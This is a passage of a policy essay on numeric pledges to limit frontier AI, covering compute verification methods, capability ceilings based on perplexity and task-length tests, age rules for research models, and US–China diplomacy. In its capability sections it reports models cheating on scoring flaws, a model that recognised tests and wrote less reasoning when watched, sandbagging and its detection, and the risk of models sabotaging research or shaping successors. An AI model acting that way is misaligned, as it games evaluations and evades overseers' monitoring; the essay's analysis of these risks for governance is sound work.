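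IFP wants companies to start publishing some figures now, including how they divide compute between pretraining, later stages of training, other research and commercial inference. It opposes a legal duty to publish them, and would limit legal mandates to subjects such as risk management and incidents. Voluntary disclosure would be a good start, but companies are likely to disclose least when they have something to hide. A conditional limit would also need reliable figures from before the threshold was crossed, because without them auditors could not tell how much compute a company had moved.

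### What outsiders can check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides verification into the same two tasks as Lifland: checking declared compute and ruling out undeclared compute. The table combines its findings with Ansari's ratings of 20 methods.

| Method | What it can show | Ready now? | Main weakness |
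|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Chip-hours, chip types, power and network use | Yes | Leaves out developers' own data centres |
| Site inspections | How many chips are present | Yes, with access | Takes many staff; doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false labels | Yes | Depends on people speaking honestly |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how large a site is | Yes | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
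| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Only if the operator cooperates | Little testing against deliberate evasion |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared work really happened | No | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip performs | No | Years to develop and install |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they studied need years of research, but physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors inside a data centre can confirm that chips are there even if the chips can't prove their own location.

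Records and inspections are probably enough to check a pledge on chips, and an audit could catch a large breach of a pledge on training runs. A cap on R&D is harder to check because it requires a reliable way to classify work. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that cloud companies can often tell large-scale training from inference using data they already hold, without seeing a customer's code. This helps, but it doesn't separate research from other uses, because chips run inference both when an AI model answers customers and when it writes research code or generates training data.

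Classification errors can also distort the measured share of hours spent on training. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy on data from cooperative users. Suppose such a classifier mislabels 5 percent of both training hours and other hours, and a developer spends exactly 10 percent of its hours on training. The classifier would correctly label 9.5 percent of the hours as training and wrongly add 4.5 percent, for a total of 14 percent. This honest developer would appear to be cheating by about as much as the one with 50,000 hidden chips. An auditor who knew the error rates could correct the figure, but a developer could change those rates by disguising its training runs.

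Hardware could eventually make such checks more reliable. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread in 2032 at the earliest.

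A simpler option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions mainly receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart think that, with inspectors on site, operators could limit these connections by slightly modifying existing equipment. The restricted chips could then count towards a minimum for external inference without anyone examining each task. But researchers are learning to train models over slower connections, and the chips could still run an AI system that does research.

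IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people work on technical verification. It proposes a competition in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use real chips, then win prizes for breaking their agreements undetected or for proving that another team broke theirs. This would address the biggest gap in the evidence, since a method that works on cooperative users may fail once someone has a reason to defeat it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative still describes its researchers as "cautious optimists", because some checks already work and investment could add many more within a few years.

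### Trade secrets and security

Giving auditors more access increases the risk of leaks. Competitors could learn how a model works from training code and experiment logs, and a spy who gained an auditor's access might steal the model itself. Devices that intercept data moving between chips could also expose customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it, especially if the same equipment can switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

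Auditors can reduce these risks by collecting less information. They could re-run samples of work in a secure data centre that both sides trust, or use an AI inspector that reads the records and reports only whether the company kept its pledge, and then wipe its memory. The inspector would have to be trustworthy, which is hard to establish when the agreement exists partly because people don't fully trust AI systems.

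The percentage of compute a company devotes to each use is much less sensitive than its code. Rivals would learn how heavily the company was investing in research, but IFP considers such commercial concerns manageable. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, but journalists used its prospectus to estimate how much compute went to customers and how much to research. A quarterly figure for each main use, signed by an auditor, would reveal little more about Anthropic's technology than investors can already work out.

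## Pledges to limit AI capabilities

A capability pledge is a promise not to train or use a model above a stated level of ability, either at all or until certain safeguards are in place. It addresses the risk more directly than a compute pledge, because a model that can break into hospital networks is equally dangerous whether its developer trained it with 10^26 FLOP or a tenth of that. Unlike a compute limit, a capability limit does not have to be lowered as training methods improve.

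Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers capability limits to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would block models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He would have a qualified agency set the thresholds and proposes no values himself.

Choosing a numeric limit on capabilities is harder than choosing a compute limit. An auditor can measure compute by counting chips and hours, but capabilities have to be measured with tests, and the results depend on which tasks the testers pick and how they score them. NATO allies faced a similar choice, and they measure defence spending rather than how well their armies could fight.

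Outsiders also can't observe an AI model's capabilities from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that arms treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count, and that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from afar. A data centre training a more capable model looks much like one answering users' questions, so checking a capability pledge requires people inside the company.

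### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

Hours after Amodei published his November essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied by proposing a limit on AI capabilities that could rise. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly.

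Developers would pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability (how well people can see and understand what a model is doing) because more capable models have become harder to monitor. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

This is a conditional pledge, like several of those at Copenhagen, and it has the same gap. OpenAI gives no number for the first threshold and no test of monitorability, and it doesn't say who would decide whether a company has passed. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

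OpenAI is more specific about the measure, proposing perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. It has also published its own perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. Testers measure perplexity on text the model did not see in training.

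Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15

The model's perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

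OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's figures in its *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He didn't state which logarithm he used, so the last two columns below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice. The final column is a geometric mean.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
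| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

By Pachocki's account, the seemingly small step from 0.91 to 0.76 separates a model that could reason usefully in writing from one that produced groundbreaking mathematics. He concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. He doesn't propose 0.70 as a limit. It would be an obvious first one, but a company that promised to stop there would not know which abilities it was giving up.

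Perplexity still has advantages over ordinary tests. Pachocki notes that the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were of little use by GPT-4, while perplexity has remained informative. It could also show a general improvement before anyone had thought to test for the specific danger that improvement brought.

### What perplexity leaves out

The figures describe only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A 2023 pledge to stay near GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

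The lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's test is also unknown. It must be above zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.60, but only 17 percent if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so equally spaced thresholds would allow a larger leap at each step.

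He also says laboratories are hard to compare because they train on different mixtures of data and use different test sets. OpenAI's test is a snapshot of its own code, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival that trained on less code could score worse on this test while matching OpenAI in biology or persuasion.

Laboratories also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, and their negative log-probabilities each total 200. One model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives log-perplexities of 0.8 and 1.0. A pledge not to go below 0.9 would therefore stop the first developer but not the second.

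Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing by bytes instead, which gives both models in the example a score of 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft also showed that a direct comparison is possible. It ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test with OpenAI's permission, divided the text the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Bits per byte doesn't solve the problem of whose text to use. The best remedy would probably be for an independent body to keep several secret collections of text, covering code, science and ordinary prose, and run every company's base model on all of them. Until then, a company could set its pledge relative to its own earlier models, as countries measure emission cuts against their own base years. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one family of models matters most at first.

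### Task length and the scoring of cheating

The length of task a model can complete is a measure that is easier to picture. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, or whose length experts have estimated, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. A model with a 24-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that would take a skilled person 24 hours, however quickly the model itself finishes.

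A company could pledge not to build a model with a time horizon above 24 hours. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Only the first figure is below 24 hours, so whether such a model complied with the pledge would depend on the scoring rule.

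Suppose, for example, that a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 24 hours. It succeeds without cheating in 8, cheats in 6 and fails in 6.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Horizon above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 8 of 20, or 40% | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 8 of 14, or 57% | Yes |
| Count it as success | 14 of 20, or 70% | Yes |

METR calls none of its three figures robust, so none should be treated as the model's true horizon. The parties to a pledge need to agree before the test on how to count cheating. Counting it as failure suits a test of useful work but not a ceiling, because a model that cheats more would look less capable and its developer would gain room to continue. Counting it as success would overstate what the model can do, but it would give the developer a reason to stop the cheating. Evaluators should also repair the flaws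 that the model exploited and rerun those tasks.

Even with an agreed rule, long horizons take a lot of work to measure. A 270-hour task is nearly seven working weeks for one person, and testers need many such tasks to get a reliable result. The pledge must also specify the success rate. A model that completes day-long tasks 50 percent of the time may complete only much shorter ones 90 percent of the time, so a ceiling based on 90 percent success would permit a far more capable model than a ceiling of the same length based on 50 percent.

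### An index or a test for each danger

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best known, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The AI Futures Project suggests using a similar index to check whether limits on compute are working, and including some private benchmarks that developers can't prepare for.

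An index is harder to distort than one test, but it can hide the capabilities a safety pledge is meant to limit. The scores in this example are invented, and the index is a simple average, unlike Epoch's.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Biology | Hacking | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Model B | 45 | 45 | 65 | 65 | 55 |

A ceiling of 60 would treat the models alike, though Model B is much more useful to someone planning an attack. A developer could offset a gain in hacking with a loss in mathematics. North Sea ministers closed a similar loophole in 1990 by applying their target to each toxic substance separately.

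Tests for specific dangerous abilities do the same for AI. Evaluators might check whether a model can break into a simulated company network without help, or guide a beginner through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Thresholds based on these tests are the easiest to justify to the public because they refer to a recognisable harm.

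Its weakness is that evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. Realistic tests of biological skills also raise their own safety problems, so testers often use written questions or harmless substitutes, which may not predict well what a model could help someone do in a laboratory.

A workable pledge would probably use both kinds of measure. A broad one, such as perplexity or an index, could trigger closer examination, and tests for specific dangers could then determine whether the developer may continue. The developer would have to pass each test separately instead of averaging the results.

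### Keeping a ceiling meaningful

Tests saturate when models come close to full marks. If one model gets 97 of 100 questions right and the next gets 98, the difference could be luck, and a much better model could add at most two more points. A pledge therefore has to set its ceiling at a score where the test still separates models clearly. Evaluators should add harder tasks well before models approach full marks, then run the same models on the old and new versions to convert the ceiling from one to the other. Governments likewise recalculate their base-year emissions when they improve their inventories, so that the figures stay comparable.

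Test results also depend on the software around a model. The same model can do much more with a web browser, a place to keep notes, several attempts at each problem and a program that divides work among copies. A developer that wanted to stay under a ceiling could give evaluators the model with few tools and build better ones after the test. Evaluators should use the best software available, including the developer's own, and count the highest score. They should repeat the test when better software appears, because it can put a model over the ceiling without any further training.

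A safety margin below the ceiling also helps. If better software has typically doubled a model's time horizon within a year of its release, a company with a ceiling of 24 hours should stop at 12 hours. The size of the margin is a guess, but omitting the margin amounts to assuming that nobody will find a better way to use the model.

Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests about half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. This is a problem for OpenAI's proposal, which makes monitorability the condition for passing the first threshold.

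A model that recognises a test does not necessarily sandbag, or deliberately fail it. But if a model could solve 60 percent of the tasks, recognised half of all the tasks as tests and deliberately failed those, it would score about 30 percent. Its developer might also train it to underperform, since a company bound by a capability ceiling wants a low score, unlike one launching a product.

The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could detect sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on the kind of task in the test. If a little training raises the score a lot, the model probably had the ability already. The project also proposes using automated auditors to search a company's research records for signs that it trained a model to fail. Both checks are reasonable but require access to the model's weights and the company's internal records, which is far more access than most outside testers receive.

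Timing is the hardest problem to remove. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but can learn what the model can do only by testing it, and by then the model may already exceed the ceiling. Small runs help developers forecast a larger model's perplexity, but not which abilities it will have.

The best remedy is to test at intervals during training and pause at a level safely below the ceiling. Perplexity suits this because developers can measure it on every saved version of the model with little compute. Later stages of training need separate tests because they can add abilities without changing perplexity. Amodei wants companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they release it.

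A pledge should also specify what happens if a model exceeds the capability limit. The developer can lock the model away or delete it, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air after a country misses its target. The breach does little harm if the developer notices quickly and nobody has used or stolen the model. An agreement could require the developer to report the result to an evaluator within a day and stop all other use of the model until the safeguards are ready.

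### Capping the models used for AI research

The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research. Companies could keep training and selling better models. In the project's preferred version, they could conduct AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An alternative would allow any model below a set score on Epoch's index, but the project considers that more complicated.

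The age rule avoids most of the problems above, because an auditor needs a date instead of a test score. It works like Anthropic's 14-day wait, but the delay is almost twenty times as long. Its effect grows with the speed of progress. If a model's time horizon doubles every *D* months, a nine-month-old model has 2^(−9/*D*) times the horizon of the newest one. The table assumes that the newest model has a horizon of 24 hours.

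| Time horizon doubles every | Horizon of the nine-month-old model |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 14.3 hours |
| 6 months | 8.5 hours |
| 3 months | 3 hours |

People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development might accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. Compared with the minimums for customers and safety research, the rule leads to faster progress in the project's model while AI is relatively weak and slower progress once it is strong.

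The delay also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its own goals. And it would probably lead companies to release models to the public before using them in their own research, so society would have some time to discover their effects.

Under the rule, the hard part for auditors would be deciding from what a model was doing whether it was conducting or assisting with AI research, rather than measuring its ability. The project thinks this is feasible with practice. It would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies used them to hide other work.

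The starting date must also be defined. If fine-tuning didn't restart the nine months, a company could train an old model to have all the research skills of its newest one. But a company couldn't fix a fault without losing the use of the model if every small update restarted them. One solution would be to restart the nine months only when later training used more than a small share of the original compute. The European Commission uses a similar test to decide who counts as a model's developer, but its threshold of a third would be much too high here, because a modest amount of further training can add a great deal of skill.

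The age rule also sets no upper limit on capability. If models became dangerous enough, a nine-month-old one could be too capable to trust with research. The version based on Epoch's index would prevent that, but it would bring back the measurement problems.

### Limiting risk directly

The AI Futures Project would ideally go beyond limiting capabilities and limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to catastrophe, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The project's example is a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. A developer with better safeguards could then build more capable models than a careless rival, which a fixed capability limit would not allow.

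Three companies at the one percent level for 18 months would together create a 42 percent chance of catastrophe if the risks were independent. The project admits that the figure is enormous by the standards of other industries, and compares it with an American aviation rule that allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

A risk limit comes closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to check. If one assessor estimates a 1 percent chance of harm in a given month and another estimates 10 percent, the month will most likely pass without harm, and neither will learn much from it. Companies would also press assessors for lower estimates. A capability score is a less direct guide to danger, but another laboratory can repeat the test.

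## Whether governments and AI companies would join and keep such pledges

An AI developer that slows down, like a country that cuts emissions, bears the whole burden and shares the benefit. The developer's rivals may also overtake it. Many people in government think that a lead in AI could let one country dominate others, a risk that a country doesn't run by closing its coal plants. Donald Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, said "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

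In AI, a rival can also undo much of the benefit of restraint. If a developer holds back a dangerous model for two months and a rival releases an equivalent one after a month, the restraint delays the danger by only a month. By contrast, most of the carbon dioxide that a country avoids emitting stays out of the air, although some polluting production may move abroad.

### When slowing down is worthwhile

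In this example (the author's own), two developers each decide whether to slow down. Slowing costs a developer *c* in lost revenue. If one races while the other slows, the racer gains a lead worth *L* and the other loses the same amount. Either could cause a disaster, so the danger falls only if both slow. That reduction in danger is worth *B* to each.

A developer that slows down instead of racing loses *c* + *L* whatever its rival does, and gains *B* only if the rival slows too. It should therefore slow down if *pB* is greater than *c* + *L*, where *p* is the probability that the rival slows.

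| Benefit if both slow (*B*) | Lost revenue (*c*) | Value of the lead (*L*) | Confidence needed that the rival will slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | Slowing never pays |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 83% |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 33% |

In the top row, each developer would gain 2 if both slowed down, but could gain 3 by breaking the deal. That pledge would not hold without penalties, however much the developers reported. In the other rows, a joint slowdown can hold without penalties, provided each developer trusts the other enough. Verification is most useful in these rows because it can build that trust.

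A shared belief that the race is dangerous raises *B*, and several leading developers now express that belief. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the industry needs to "pace the frontier". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. Such statements are easy to make, so the pauses and delays that companies carried out are better evidence of what they believe.

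Having few participants also helps. If a developer is 90 percent sure that each rival will slow down, and the rivals decide independently, it can be 73 percent sure that three rivals will all slow down but only 35 percent sure that ten will. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*, so one government could regulate most of it.

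Because advanced chips come from few suppliers, governments can deny them to anyone who breaks a limit, a penalty that climate agreements lack. But at present the United States restricts sales to China mainly to protect its own lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* reports that the United States tightened the rules again on 16 November, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If China expects these restrictions whatever its developers do about safety, the threat of losing chips gives it no reason to accept a limit. The threat will also weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

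Developers can sustain restraint most easily when they would bear the harm themselves. A company whose model weights are stolen loses its investment, and one whose agents break into other companies' systems may face lawsuits. Avoiding those losses can justify a delay even if no rival also delays. Anthropic's six-week delay fits this pattern because it was partly meant to guard against theft. Companies are therefore more likely to keep a pledge to delay training until security improves than a pledge to slow down for the world's benefit.

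### Pledges that depend on rivals

A company can avoid the risk of slowing down alone by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. According to The Indian Express, Amodei takes this position towards China, arguing that American companies should not slow down while Chinese laboratories are free to continue.

A promise to match a rival's slowdown can reassure a rival that wants to slow down but fears being exploited. But if two companies each make this promise, both can keep it while racing indefinitely, because neither has to slow down first. The Copenhagen pledges that depended on "comparable" efforts had a similar weakness, because nobody was responsible for deciding when the condition was met.

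A conditional pledge needs a start date, a list of the rivals it depends on and someone to certify what they have done. It should probably also take effect even if one rival refuses to join. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with a 90 percent chance of joining. A pledge that requires all five has a 59 percent chance of taking effect, while one that requires any four has a 92 percent chance. The Paris Agreement used a similar threshold, taking effect once 55 parties with 55 percent of global emissions had joined. In AI, however, a single holdout could take the lead, so the pledge should let members withdraw if the holdout gets too close to them.

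Lifland also describes pledges triggered by a company's own risk assessment or by the capabilities of its models. These can take effect whether or not anyone else acts, but they don't address the company's fear of falling behind.

The terms also affect leaders and followers differently. Amodei argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. China has little reason to accept a deal that keeps it permanently behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel reported by VOA that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. A ceiling on capabilities might suit China better than a limit on growth, since a country that starts behind can still reach the ceiling. The United States would probably prefer a limit on growth for the same reason.

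### How often to review a pledge

Paris pledges come up for renewal every five years, which would be far too slow for AI if capabilities keep growing quickly. If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/4) in *m* months.

| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth | A 24-hour task length becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 40 hours |
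| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 68 hours |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times | 192 hours |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times | 1,536 hours |
| 5 years | 15 | 32,768 times | 786,432 hours |

The final figure is nearly 400 years of full-time work for one person. The trend could easily slow down or stop being measurable long before then, so this is not a forecast. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact pace. If task length doubled every seven months, it would still grow about 11-fold in two years and 380-fold in five.

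If capabilities double every *D* months and the parties can tolerate growth by a factor of *k* between reviews, they should meet every *D* × log₂(*k*) months. With a four-month doubling time, keeping growth below 50 percent would require meeting about every ten weeks. The schedule must also allow for the time each review takes. If evaluators and negotiators take two months to finish a quarterly review, the new terms arrive after five months, when task length has grown 2.4-fold. Expert reviewers under the Paris Agreement have up to 12 months, during which task length would grow eightfold.

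Proposals for AI treaties already call for more frequent reviews. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites one in which governments would meet at least once a year to revise a compute threshold. It also cites Heim and Koessler, who suggest that thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months.

Governments could hardly negotiate by consensus every quarter. COP31 ran almost 50 hours late and still produced no pact. It would be more practical for them to agree on a formula for the limit on training compute and let a technical body apply it each quarter. For example, if the compute needed to train a given model halves every year, the limit on each training run has to fall by about 16 percent a quarter to keep capabilities level. Companies could then plan their data centres around a predictable limit, and governments could meet once a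 year to reconsider the formula. An unexpectedly large jump in test scores should trigger an extra meeting.

### Diplomacy between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and China's State Council promised one "in November", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither statement limits what either country may build.

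Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the agreement also does not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

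*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a more detailed agenda. It said Chinese negotiators wanted to discuss how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if a government doesn't report one. If the two governments agreed on answers, the channel could become a modest numeric pledge, such as a promise to notify the other side within 48 hours of any incident that disrupts a hospital or power grid. Each government could check the other's record, at least for incidents that reached its own territory.

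Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

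The leaders' meeting produced a general principle. Officials were due to hold the next round of the separate technical dialogue on AI on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but it is unclear whether they met that day or agreed on anything.

Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reports that both governments have rejected calls to slow development. Xi speaks more readily about preventing risks, and in Shenzhen he called for AI to remain "under human control", as quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

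Trump's position on AI rules has shifted slightly. Before the September summit he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation", and afterwards he said he was open to moderate safety rules as long as they wouldn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value". An agreement on testing or incidents could fit within that position, but a cap on compute probably couldn't.

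### States without frontier developers

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories included European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and leaders from Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Mesazhi counts twenty countries and the EU, while Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

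The call asks developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also proposes that UN members explore creating a new institution to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. It does not specify the thresholds, and it creates no legal duties.

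The call doesn't ask anyone to slow down either, and Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) reports that the signatories reject the idea. Their position is in some tension with von der Leyen's. She had called for pacing frontier models five days earlier, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

Many of these governments want more AI of their own. Europe has only about 5 percent of global AI computing capacity, and an EU envoy said in November that it had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). A limit set at today's frontier would leave Europe room to grow, but a limit on growth could lock in its disadvantage, so governments may find the first much easier to support.

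Counting signatories is even less informative for AI than for climate change, because most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, whereas nearly all have emissions to cut. Countries without one can still contribute. Those that host data centres can require operators to report who uses them, which would make it harder for a developer to evade a limit by renting chips abroad. The EU can also set conditions for selling AI services in its large market. These governments would probably gain more influence by promising such measures than by promising to restrain frontier developers they don't have.

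### Competition law and secrecy

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or to delay their products. An agreement among AI companies to cap research or postpone training could look like a violation. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Good intentions do not always protect an agreement between competitors from competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. But in 1999, the Commission let washing machine makers jointly stop selling their least efficient models because the benefits outweighed the loss of choice.

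A company can usually limit itself without breaking competition law. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier, because it may look like an invitation to collude. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, an advertising company whose chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war. A safety pledge might be treated more leniently because that case concerned prices, but company lawyers have reason to be cautious.

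Governments could remove most of the uncertainty by setting the limit themselves or by passing a narrow exemption for specified safety measures. The exemption should not cover agreements about prices or customers, since developers could otherwise use a safety agreement to protect their profits. Having each company give its figures to an auditor instead of to its rivals would also help.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle between governments. A report of an AI break-in can reveal which systems are vulnerable, and Triolo thinks how long the incident channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Governments will also want to exempt military work. Any chips they leave out of the count would weaken a compute cap as much as hidden chips would.

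### The case for starting with reporting

Lifland and the Institute for Progress want companies to begin by disclosing how they use their compute. On diplomacy, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". Reporting requires little sacrifice, and auditors can find mistakes in their methods before anyone's limit depends on the results. The voluntary system for trade in dangerous chemicals worked like this before it became a treaty.

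The strongest reply is that governments and companies may agree to report and then go no further. Countries agreed on MRV in Copenhagen in 2009, but the first reports under common Paris rules were not due until the end of 2024. At the pace assumed above, task length would grow 64-fold during even a two-year trial. Reporting alone would also do nothing in the case shown in the top row of the first table, where each developer gains by racing even if it knows that the other has slowed down.

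Both problems are easier to avoid if the reporting agreement includes a deadline for setting the first limit. For example, companies could report for two quarters and then either adopt a limit or explain publicly why they won't. They could still refuse, but they couldn't justify it by saying the trial was unfinished.

### The case for a binding treaty from the outset

Scholefield and colleagues want governments to adopt a treaty that requires strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. Auditors would check models, security and company management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues argue that harm from AI crosses borders and that competition could lead states to neglect safety. A binding treaty with a power to pause development could address the fear of slowing down alone,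 which voluntary pledges do little to reduce.

Supporters of a treaty can also point out that developers could do irreversible damage before a voluntary system matured. US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says it can't wait until 2027.

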